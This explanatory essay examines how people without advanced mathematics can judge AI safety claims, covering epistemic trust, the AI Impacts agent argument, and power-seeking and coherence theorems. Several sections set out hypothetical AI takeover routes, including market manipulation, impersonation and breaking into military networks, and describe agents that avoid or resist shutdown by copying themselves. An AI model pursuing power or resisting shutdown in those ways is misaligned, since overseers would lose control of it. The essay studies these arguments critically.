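# How people without advanced mathematics judge claims about AI safety

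## The problem of judging what one cannot check

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Researchers write much of this work in terms of mathematics and computer science, but most of the people who have to act on their conclusions, including ministers, judges and voters, have no training in either. In this report, a non-specialist is a person without university-level mathematics or training in machine learning, however educated otherwise. An AI safety claim is a statement that an AI system, or AI development in general, is or is not dangerous, or that a given measure makes it safe. "This model cannot help anyone build a weapon" and "systems like this will escape human control" are both safety claims, and readers have an equal need to check them.

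In September 2025, Joseph posted *(More) recommendations for non-technical readings on AI?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Joseph (2025) asked whether someone without a degree in computer science or mathematics, or the equivalent knowledge, faces "a pretty tight limit" on what they can learn about AI. He had already read several books on AI risk, taken an online course on AI safety and spent a few months learning to program, and he worked for an organisation that aims to keep AI from going badly.

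He had asked for reading once before, under the name Lemien. In *Recommendations for non-technical books on AI?* (Lemien, 2022), he estimated that about half of what he read repeated the same few ideas, as if he had passed the first-year course for non-technical students and every further book was another first-year course. Most replies suggested books on related subjects such as geopolitics and regulation. One person in the thread wanted a book that set out every step of the argument that AI is dangerous, so that a reader could pick out the step to disagree with. Lemien suggested a journalist's book, arguing that the gain in readability far outweighed the loss of rigour. That may be good advice for a newcomer, but it is less useful to someone looking for the weak step, which could easily be in a part the author simplified.

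### What a machine-learning system is

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. In a chatbot, the input is text that software has converted into numbers, and the output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are meaningless. During training, a program compares the output with the fragment that actually came next in some document, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. The program repeats this an enormous number of times.

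Suppose a network has a single parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. If *w* is 2, an input of 3 gives 6. If the right answer was 9, the output was too low, so the program raises *w* a little, perhaps to 2.3, and the next attempt gives 6.9. Large networks have billions of parameters, and the program uses calculus to work out whether to raise or lower each one. Developers usually add a later stage of training that makes the network more likely to give answers that people rated highly or that passed an automatic check.

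Nobody writes a neural network's behaviour by hand. When a payroll program gets someone's salary wrong, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code. When a neural network gives a wrong answer, the engineer can inspect the billions of numbers inside it, but hardly any of them have a meaning a person can recognise. Researchers have made some progress in interpreting these numbers, but developers still learn most of what they know about how a system will behave by trying it out.

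An AI system is aligned when it does what the people responsible for it intend, in new situations as well as familiar ones. It is misaligned when its behaviour serves some other end. For example, a system trained on people's ratings of its answers might give answers that please the raters rather than answers that are true. Tests can miss this because they cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. This is one reason some researchers use mathematics to draw conclusions about situations they haven't tested, but many readers can't follow the mathematics.

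### Judging the argument and judging the people

Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation. One patient reads the clinical trial behind the recommendation to find out how many people took part, how the doctors decided who would have the operation, and how many in each group were alive five years later. This is direct assessment, which means judging a claim by examining the argument and evidence for it. Another patient instead checks how many of these operations the surgeon has done, how his patients fared, and what other surgeons think of him. This is indirect assessment, which means judging a claim by examining the people and institutions that make it.

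In practice, direct assessment and trust overlap. The patient with the trial report trusts the researchers to have counted the deaths honestly. The patient with the surgeon's record also has to assess some things directly, because a surgeon who accepts only healthy patients will have a good record whatever his skill.

Indirect assessment alone can show whether there is good reason to believe a claim. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition that the hearer understands but has never considered. The hearer has good reason to believe it if they recognise the passer-by as a professor of mathematics, but not if the passer-by is nine years old. The proposition and the hearer's mathematical ability are the same in both cases.

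### Epistemic dependence

Epistemic dependence means having to rely on what others know because one cannot check it oneself. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985), a philosopher, begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them, and for some he doubts he could gather it even if he checked nothing else. He believes that relativity physics is correct, for example, but he struggled with first-year calculus and cannot read the books that support his belief.

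Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe a claim without having evidence for it. Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim and a layman has none, but the layman has good reason to think that the expert has done the necessary inquiry. Then the layman has a good reason to believe the claim, though a peculiar one, because it is not evidence that the claim is true. The case for the claim gets no stronger when the layman learns that the expert has evidence for it, and a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who holds the evidence itself. Hardwig accepts this kind of reason because the alternative looks worse. If only first-hand evidence made a belief rational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them would hold a smaller share of the relevant evidence.

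Hardwig concludes that a layman may put objections to an expert but must let the expert decide whether they are any good. A patient should not read up on an illness and then make the diagnosis. It is sensible to ask other physicians about a cardiologist, but the patient is then just relying on more doctors. Hardwig makes one large exception: the layman may refuse to defer if there is reason to think the expert is biased, dishonest or unwilling to contradict colleagues. Such suspicions matter more for laymen than among peers, because peers can detect bias by testing the argument itself. The exception matters for AI because the people who know a system best tend to work for the company that sells it, and organisations that warn of danger tend to depend on donors who already share the worry.

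The rest of Hardwig's argument applies less well to AI than it may seem, because it depends on a condition. He defines an expert as someone who has carried out sustained and systematic inquiry, and he holds that the expert's view is more likely to be right where such inquiry is both necessary to settle the question and capable of settling it. Whether a proof contains a gap is such a question, but whether systems that nobody has built yet will escape human control may not be. Years of study make a person better informed about the second question, but it is much less clear how much they improve the odds of being right. Hardwig also limits his argument to propositions for which there is evidence, so it does not cover how much danger is worth accepting. He grants that where the best experts disagree, the layman may have to suspend belief.

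Hardwig returned to the subject in a 1991 paper about trust. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) reconstructs the argument. In a large research project, each member has first-hand evidence for one piece of the result, and perhaps only one member understands how the pieces add up to the conclusion. Most members cannot establish that the others did their parts properly, so no one can know the conclusion without trusting the others' competence and character. According to Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, Hardwig argues that fear of punishment cannot replace this trust because penalties for scientific fraud are often absent or ineffective. He calls knowledge that depends on such trust "blind".

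Goldman objects to that word because it seems to imply that a layperson can never be justified in trusting an expert, when people can find out a lot about the person who is speaking. Other critics make a similar point, and Miller and Freiman list the indirect evidence these critics have in mind: several sources that confirm the same report, signs of sincerity and competence, and an expert's record of successful predictions. Miller responds with the example of a scientist who accepts a colleague's result. The scientist has exactly the same evidence about the colleague whether the colleague's data are sound or defective, but gains knowledge only if the data are sound, which depends on the colleague.

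Both sides seem to be partly right. Evidence about a speaker can make trust reasonable, and people can be better or worse at collecting it, but it does not remove the need for trust.

### Specialists depend on one another too

Experts also rely on claims they cannot check, as Hardwig argues in the last third of his 1985 paper. His main example is a physics article with 99 authors, which reports an experiment on short-lived particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. About fifty physicists collected the data. The team then split into five groups, which looked through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article was obtained. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

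Mathematicians face this problem too, even though a proof is open to anyone able to follow it. According to *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010), many of them use published theorems in their own work without having read the proofs, sometimes because they lack the background. Peer review is a weaker safeguard than an outsider might suppose, since a journal editor typically asks a single referee for a report, and referees disagree about whether checking the proof is their job. The paper quotes the mathematician Hales, who wondered whether he could cite a fundamental theorem with a 1,728-page proof. He thought he would be lucky to get through it in a year, and asked whether the reputations of the author and the editors might be enough.

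Mathematicians also judge claims by who makes them. When Louis de Branges announced in 1984 that he had proved the Bieberbach conjecture, a famous problem about the size of the coefficients in certain functions, other mathematicians did not immediately believe him, because several of his earlier announcements had been wrong. According to ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021), a team at the Steklov Institute then worked through the proof, filled in a few gaps and accepted it. His colleagues first assessed the claim indirectly, as a non-specialist who knew his record could also have done. The Steklov team checked the proof directly, and most people who have relied on the theorem since have presumably relied on that team or others like it.

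So the non-specialist's position differs from the specialist's in degree, though the difference is large. A researcher can ask a collaborator a question and tell whether the answer makes sense. Miller and Freiman describe fieldwork in which scientists did this and judged their colleagues partly by how they handled requests for clarification. A researcher who suspects a mistake can also choose one result and check it properly. Joseph can ask the same questions, but he will be slower to notice a bad answer and will have to take somebody's word more often.

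Joseph's question also combines two things a person might want. *Trust and the epistemic goods*, a short essay on trust from Cardiff University, points out that taking a doctor's word can give a patient knowledge, and that when the stakes are high people often also want to understand why things are as they are. The limit Joseph suspects is probably real for understanding, at least where the reasons are mathematical. It is looser for reasonable belief, which he can often reach by relying on other people. How much he loses overall depends on questions that the general philosophy of trust leaves open: what the mathematics does in claims about AI safety, how a person can judge those claims without it, and what follows for that person's say in decisions about AI.

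## Which AI safety claims depend on mathematics

Joseph's lack of advanced mathematics hinders him more in checking some AI safety claims than others. These claims fall into five kinds, based on what a person has to do to check them.

Many AI safety claims are arguments from premises stated in plain language. To check one, a reader asks whether each premise is true and whether the conclusion follows. The best-known example is roughly that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, fail to give them the right goals, and then lose control of the future.

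A theorem is a statement proved from stated assumptions. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* discusses theorems that others have used to argue that AI agents with many different goals would seek power. Checking the proof of such a theorem requires mathematics, but whether its assumptions fit any real AI system is a separate question.

Some safety claims are measurements, meaning results that somebody found by testing a system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from 2022 in which researchers got an AI system meant for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Checking such a result takes some statistics and, in this case, some chemistry.

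Forecasting models start from assumptions about how quantities change and calculate what happens next. Several build on I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving it and could soon become far more intelligent than people. Mathematics is used to work out what follows from the assumptions, but it rarely helps in deciding whether to accept them.

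The remaining kind of claim is a personal probability, such as someone's estimate of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* reports that median estimates among groups such as AI researchers and forecasting experts are often between about 0.4% and 5%. People often make such estimates without a calculation, which leaves a mathematician nothing extra to check.

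Warnings and assurances usually mix these kinds of claims. A company that says its new model is safe to release will typically offer measurements and a plain argument that the tests covered what matters. A reader who can't assess the statistics can still question that argument.

### One argument, premise by premise

AI Impacts is a research group that collects evidence and arguments about the future of AI. Its list begins with an argument it calls "competent non-aligned agents", which goes as follows:

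1. People will build AI systems that are agents, meaning that they pursue goals on their own.
2. People will not work out how to give these systems goals that are compatible with human welfare and values.
3. Developers will build or select systems that are highly competent, so the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. Therefore AI systems will control most of the future and steer it against human welfare.

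The longer version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, also assumes that AI at least as capable as any human at nearly everything will arrive at some point, and that nobody takes special action to reduce the risk. The argument is therefore about what happens by default, and someone who expects governments to act in time could accept it and still be fairly optimistic.

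Whether people will build agents depends mostly on companies and what their customers will pay for. Companies already sell systems that carry out tasks on their own, so few people would dispute a weak form of the premise. AI Impacts gives two further reasons for it. The first is that training may produce systems that pursue goals even when nobody intended that, and judging this requires some knowledge of current systems. The second is "coherence arguments", which draw on mathematical results about consistent choice and may imply that a system with some tendency to pursue goals will come to pursue them more strongly. Only this last reason relies on mathematics, and the premise doesn't depend on it.

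The main objection is that a useful agent need not be single-minded. AI Impacts suggests that an ordinary horse, which has aims of a sort, is worth more than a horse that would stop at nothing to achieve them. Defenders reply that customers will want systems that can carry out long projects, which requires them to keep finding ways around obstacles. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* even treats skill at long tasks and wanting things as more or less the same thing. That seems too strong, because a chess program can plan many moves ahead but does nothing to stop someone tipping over the board. A defender could answer that a chess program only has to deal with obstacles on the board, whereas a system in charge of a building project would have to deal with people.

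To judge the claim that people won't manage to give AI systems acceptable goals, a reader needs philosophy and knowledge of how training works. AI Impacts points out that nobody has a description of what any human being wants, let alone what humanity wants, and that nobody knows how to give a powerful system a particular goal. A non-specialist can think about how to describe human wants as well as most engineers can, but has to take the engineers' word that nobody knows how to give a system a particular goal. Mathematics would become central if somebody claimed to have proved that an alignment method works.

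Critics of this premise say that the goals don't have to be perfect. People's values already differ a good deal, and a system that learned one person's values imperfectly might differ from that person no more than other people do. The usual reply is that other people have limited power, while a small difference could matter enormously in a system that achieves whatever it aims at. AI Impacts considers it unclear how large a difference would be fatal, and nobody seems to have a good way to find out.

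Whether a competent AI system could gain power depends largely on how institutions work. Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, allies and legal authority, and people will have their own AI tools to use against a hostile system. There may also be limits to what intelligence can add. At noughts and crosses, even the most intelligent player can't reliably beat a competent opponent. Anyone with enough patience can prove this by listing the positions, but there is no such proof for persuasion or war. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that a far more intelligent system might make up for its initial disadvantages by making money on financial markets, impersonating people and breaking into military networks. People already do all of these things, so a non-specialist can form some idea of what they involve. It is harder to judge whether a system could do enough of them while others were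 trying to stop it.

AI Impacts also objects that the whole argument seems to apply to corporations, which pursue goals that are not quite those of humanity and are more competent than any individual, yet have not ended civilisation. One reply is that corporations are made of people and that governments can fine them or break them up, whereas a highly intelligent AI system might find loopholes faster than regulators could close them. Knowing some company law would help a person assess this reply more than knowing calculus would.

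AI Impacts describes the argument as suggestive but not watertight, and says that whether it works is a quantitative question. The answer depends on how many AI systems have bad goals, how far those goals differ from ours and how much more capable the systems are than everyone else. Nobody has measured these quantities, so even a professor of mathematics would have to guess at them.

### The case in plain words and what the words hide

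Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar case to the general public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. The book is about superintelligence, which Soares defined in an interview with Persuasion as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. According to *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a summary of the central chapters on the book's website, AI systems take more initiative and pursue ends of their own as they become more intelligent. Those ends will differ at least slightly from what anyone intended, and even slight differences will be enough for the systems to prefer a world without people.

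This argument uses no equations. The authors expect AI systems to have goals nobody intended because nobody writes the systems' behaviour by hand. A reader who understands how a program makes small adjustments to a parameter knows enough mathematics to follow the reasoning. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another page on the same website, distinguishes knowing how to train a system from knowing how the trained system works inside. When an expert says that scientists understand AI, a listener can ask which of the two the expert means.

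The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, calls the basic case simple. Nobody really knows how to give AI specific goals, AI is getting smarter, and human intelligence let us replace chimpanzees, so maybe AI will replace us. This is easy to follow, partly because it claims so little. The book's title is more confident than Alexander's "maybe", and critics say the book is weakest where it tries to justify that extra confidence. A review in Lawfare lists three open questions on which the thesis depends: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with premises they don't fully explain.

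A more precise complaint concerns words such as "goal" and "agent". In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, AI Impacts warns that "goal-directedness" may mean different things at different steps of the argument. Companies may have reason to build systems that pursue goals in one sense, while the danger comes from systems that pursue goals in a much stronger sense. If so, the argument has a gap that is easy to miss because it uses the same word for both.

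A reader can test for this by replacing the word with its definition wherever it appears. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares define an AI that "wants" something as one that behaves as though it wants it, reliably steering events towards certain outcomes and adapting when circumstances change. It is believable that "companies will build systems that reliably steer towards the results customers ask for", but the claim that "systems that reliably steer towards the results customers ask for will try to take control of the world" needs much more support. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such systems will try to take control if they are sufficiently capable. Whether they would depends on what training produces, which is a technical question, though more one for experiments than for proofs. The critics are therefore right that the plain words hide technical questions, but few of those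 questions are mathematical, and readers can notice them without mathematics.

### How popular counterarguments fare

Swoboda and colleagues examined three arguments that commentators often use against worrying about human extinction from AI. They rewrote each argument as numbered premises and asked whether the premises were true. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so a reader may want to check that the team is as strict with its own replies as with the arguments.

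The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. It needs evidence that such talk has had effects, such as more hype, investment and influence for technology executives, and that these effects have crowded out other concerns. Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better. Lawmakers don't seem to have lost interest in present harms either. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that people attend to the wrong danger first, not whether the risk of extinction is real.

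According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, so working on those failings is enough and there is little need to study superintelligence. Suppose a critic describes a disaster in which nobody was obviously reckless, because many researchers each made a harmless contribution. A defender can reply that combining the contributions was careless. But if everything that goes wrong counts as a human failing, the premise is true of any technology and no longer helps anyone decide what to work on.

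The third argument relies on checkpoints, moments at which people could still step in. Steven Pinker responded to an imagined doomsday computer by saying not to build one, and in 2016 Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's chairman, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would foresee being turned off and copy itself. They think stopping before anyone builds one is more promising, but that requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

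Their reply about the off switch relies heavily on defining a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. Such a system could outwit almost any proposed safeguard. This shows what might follow if one existed, but not that one will exist or that developers would fail to learn anything from the weaker systems that came first. Pinker and Schmidt state the checkpoints argument too confidently, but it holds up better than the other two.

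### "AI is just mathematics"

The argument that AI is just mathematics and so cannot be dangerous assumes that nothing made of mathematical operations can do harm. This is an example of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must have the character of its parts. Whether a calculation can do harm depends on what its result controls. A multiplication on paper harms nobody, but a mistake in the same multiplication can kill a patient when it sets the dose in a hospital pump. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the point by comparing the claim to saying that humans are "just biochemistry". An AI is a physical machine whose operations mathematics can describe, and its outputs can reach people or move robots.

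This rebuttal removes a reason for thinking AI safe, but it does not show that AI is dangerous, since a pocket calculator also does mathematics and is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares go on to ask why operations that were enough for playing chess and writing poetry should not be enough for something more ambitious. The question is fair, but anyone who predicts a particular ability still has to argue for it. Some people who say "just mathematics" may also mean, more sensibly, that they know how present systems work and see nothing in them that resembles a will. That is an objection to the premise about agents and should be answered in the discussion of that premise.

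### Whether technical training settles the matter

One Finnish data scientist had a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science, specialising in algorithms and machine learning, and built AI systems for a living. She thought AI was statistics and programming, and that people who feared a doomsday machine did not know how it worked. Then she joined an effective altruism group, where many members took the danger seriously, and decided to read until she either agreed with them or found where she disagreed. She read two of the standard books, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*, and took a course on AI safety. In 2022 she wrote a long account of why she still had no coherent view.

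The mathematics was not what stopped her. She could name fifteen acquaintances with more mathematical talent than her, and only one of them was interested in AI safety. *Superintelligence* made her take the danger less seriously, but three people with machine-learning backgrounds told her the book had deeply influenced them.

She struggled partly because she could not work out what the other side believed. People rarely told her what they assumed about a future system's data or accuracy, and when she asked, they tended to send her a link. The terminology also made it harder. Her course described a system as deceiving its human evaluators, but she would have said that the evaluators were bad at labelling images.

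The rest was social and emotional. Either the danger was real and nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong, or the movement she had joined to do good had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave it and perhaps lose friends. She also noticed that in discussions she slipped into acting more at ease with the subject than she was, which kept her from examining what she thought.

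This is one person's account of herself, and other people with her training have reached firm views in both directions. Her reading helped her with particular arguments. For example, she could explain why a system clever enough to understand what people want would not necessarily do it, which her university's online course had got wrong. But neither her degrees nor her reading gave her a view on the whole question.

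Before she had finished either book, someone in her group told her they now took the danger less seriously because she knew about AI and did not seem to think it important.

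## What a theorem about AI does and does not prove

In the best-known disputes about theorems and AI, critics mostly argue about whether the mathematics describes any AI system that people have built or are likely to build. Few claim to have found a mistake in a proof. Non-specialists may therefore be able to judge part of these disputes, even though theorems look like the hardest safety claims for them to judge.

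On a flat surface, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. A triangle drawn on a globe from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back up to the Pole has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. The proof of the 180-degree rule is valid, but it assumes a flat surface, and the Earth's is curved. The difference is too small to matter to a farmer measuring a field, but it matters to a navigator crossing an ocean, and both can know this without following the proof.

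A bridge premise is the assumption that a mathematical result or model describes real AI systems. A farmer who uses plane geometry to measure a field similarly assumes that the field is flat enough. Proving a theorem does nothing to establish its bridge premise, and the person who proved it may have no special knowledge of whether the premise is true.

### Do optimal agents seek power?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined the old suspicion that a highly intelligent machine would try to gain power whatever its makers wanted it for. Sceptics had replied that this suspicion just projects human ambitions onto machines.

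The theorem concerns an agent in a simple imaginary world known as a Markov decision process. The world has a list of possible states, and in each one the agent picks an action that determines the next state, perhaps with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by the average reward an optimal agent could expect across many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one outcome can expect 1/2, while an agent that can pick the better of two can expect 2/3 and so has more power.

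Roughly, Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour whichever of two actions leads to the larger set of lasting outcomes, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller.

Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. The first shuts it down permanently. The second lets it choose among three other outcomes and stay with the one it chooses. If the rewards for all four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, and we ignore ties, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. An optimal agent therefore avoids shutdown with probability 3/4, although nobody gave it any wish to survive. If the second action led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99%.

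The same fraction comes out without any random draws. The rewards 10, 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them. In the paper, "most reward functions" means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the outcomes. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where a player who walks into a ghost gets one outcome and a player who stays alive can still reach thousands. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

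The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and an optimal policy. The shutdown result also counts every shuffle of the rewards equally and assumes that the agent maximizes only its average reward over the very long run. Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that learned policies are rarely optimal, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. But a few paragraphs earlier, they write that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". A hurried reader could easily take that sentence to be about AI systems.

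Applying the theorem to real systems requires two doubtful assumptions: that a trained system will behave like an optimal policy, and that its reward function can be treated as if it had been shuffled at random.

Training uses reward to adjust a system's parameters so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. It doesn't follow that the finished system is trying to get reward, or that it has found the best possible way of getting it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, addresses part of this problem by proving similar results for agents that are not optimal, including some that choose partly at random. Changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect all of these agents towards different outcomes. The results don't show that trained systems work like this. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Tadepalli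 suggest that different rewards would give a system different internal goals, but they call this speculation.

The follow-up doesn't resolve the problem with shuffling. Thorstad imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the true moral values among these acts rank another act above helping, but nobody would conclude that a fairly decent agent is likely to harm her. Developers choose rewards with some care. They might still choose badly, but the number of bad rewards available is little evidence of how often they will.

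Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how someone lists the outcomes. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If ten Dreamland states replace the single shutdown state in the example above, the best of the thirteen outcomes has a 10/13 probability, or about 77%, of being in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. A sensible agent might see that the ten states are much alike, but in that case counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, in the original example too. If agents really would go to Dreamland, their designers have an easy way to make them safe.

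A defender could answer that being switched off prevents nearly everything an agent might want to bring about, however one lists the states. That seems right for an agent with goals in the world. But the counting was supposed to help us judge whether a trained system will be such an agent.

Turner, the paper's first author, later objected to how people had used it. He came to think that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment, and that thinking of trained systems as reward maximisers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He still likes the mathematics and thinks the later results are informative about agents that do care about outcomes. He has therefore kept the theorem but given up much of the bridge premise. A reader who has never seen a Markov decision process can understand and use this information, although his later view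 could also be wrong.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes for the sake of argument that the desires of a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, are a random sample of all the desires it could have. Given any two options, Sia is then as likely to prefer the first as the second. In more complicated decisions, he finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The example with four outcomes shows the last of these biases.

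But keeping more choices open can mean risking death. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and faces the same decision each time it survives. More of the possible plans begin with playing, so a Sia with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. He concludes that the three biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

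Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal. If so, rationality alone gives an agent no reason to protect its goals. I doubt this would reassure an engineer, because an agent that still has a goal can foresee that losing it will leave the goal unachieved.

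Gallow's results also need a bridge premise, because they assume random desires, and he suspects that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. A company that cited him as proof that its system is safe would make the mistake he complains of. He thinks the question needs empirical work on what desires AI systems will have, if they have any. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar complaint in 2026 about predictions that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He wrote that people who make them mistake a vague argument about incentives for definitive proof, and that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories turn out wrong. Amodei has long experience with AI and a commercial interest in it, and he still takes the danger seriously.

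### Must a capable agent be coherent?

Some defenders of the power-seeking argument rely on older theorems about rational choice. An agent maximises expected utility if there is some way of giving each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this description exactly when they meet four conditions:

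- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing doesn't change which of them it prefers.
- Continuity: roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

A coherence argument has the further premise that an agent that breaks these conditions is liable to do worse, by its own standards, than it could have done. The conclusion is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because they will avoid doing worse in this way.

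The usual illustration is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap anything for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. The agent accepts all three trades and ends up with A again, three pennies poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent has no pennies left.

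The pump works only if the agent considers each trade separately and keeps the same preferences throughout. An agent that saw the third trade coming could refuse the first. The pump also requires a trader, or something in the world that has the same effect. The illustration concerns only transitivity, so it doesn't show that an agent must meet the other three conditions.

The bridge premise is that training, competition or a system's own efforts will remove costly patterns like this until the system's preferences meet all four conditions. This might hold for a system that trades on financial markets all day, but it is less obvious for a chatbot that nobody is trying to exploit.

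Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who wrote on the subject while at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, disputes an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he writes that people in AI safety have for years cited theorems as showing that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when a better one is available. He checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for instance, proved what follows if an agent meets the four conditions, not that an agent that doesn't meet them will lose anything.

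Thornley's main target is completeness, the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Someone might be unable to rank a holiday in Norway against one in Wales, and still be unable to when the Welsh holiday comes with £10. They aren't indifferent, because then the £10 would make them prefer Wales. They might swap Wales plus £10 for Norway, and later swap Norway for Wales alone, which leaves them £10 worse off. Thornley answers that such an agent only needs a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This prevents the second swap without requiring the agent to rank Norway against Wales.

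Some of the sharp replies to *There are no coherence theorems* disputed its use of the term "coherence theorem". Critics pointed out that the theorems are real and concern agents that are coherent in some sense, and one called it absurd to say that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is not a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that he had defined the term at the start. Another commenter objected more substantively that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of constructing a money pump. The Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists a later post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which sets out to prove a result of the disputed kind in a deliberately simple setting. How far the result extends beyond that setting needs a separate argument.

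The same page lists an older objection by Rohin Shah, a co-author of the power-seeking paper. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises expected utility perfectly if one gives the highest utility to histories of the world in which it twitches at exactly those moments. So even if every advanced system maximises some utility function, that alone doesn't imply that it has plans for the world. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that a system with somewhat inconsistent goals still has a reason to make them more consistent, which is the reasoning behind her group's premise about agents. That claim is more modest than the one Thornley attacks, and it seems to me the part of the argument most likely to survive criticism.

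Thornley has since proposed deliberately giving AI agents incomplete preferences, so that they would have no preference between being switched off sooner and later. This would offer an assurance rather than a warning, but only if training can reliably produce such preferences and keep them in place.

### Can one program check every other program for harm?

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses this result to prove that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.

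A perfect harm checker cannot exist, because it could be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, and Turing proved that nothing can do that for every program. For each program, someone could write a longer one that runs the original in isolation and then does something harmful if the original stops. The longer program would do harm only if the original stops, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether the original stops.

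For example, the first part of a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and the second part could open the gates of a dam if it finds one. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to prove that no such number exists. A perfect harm checker would settle the question by examining a few lines of code.

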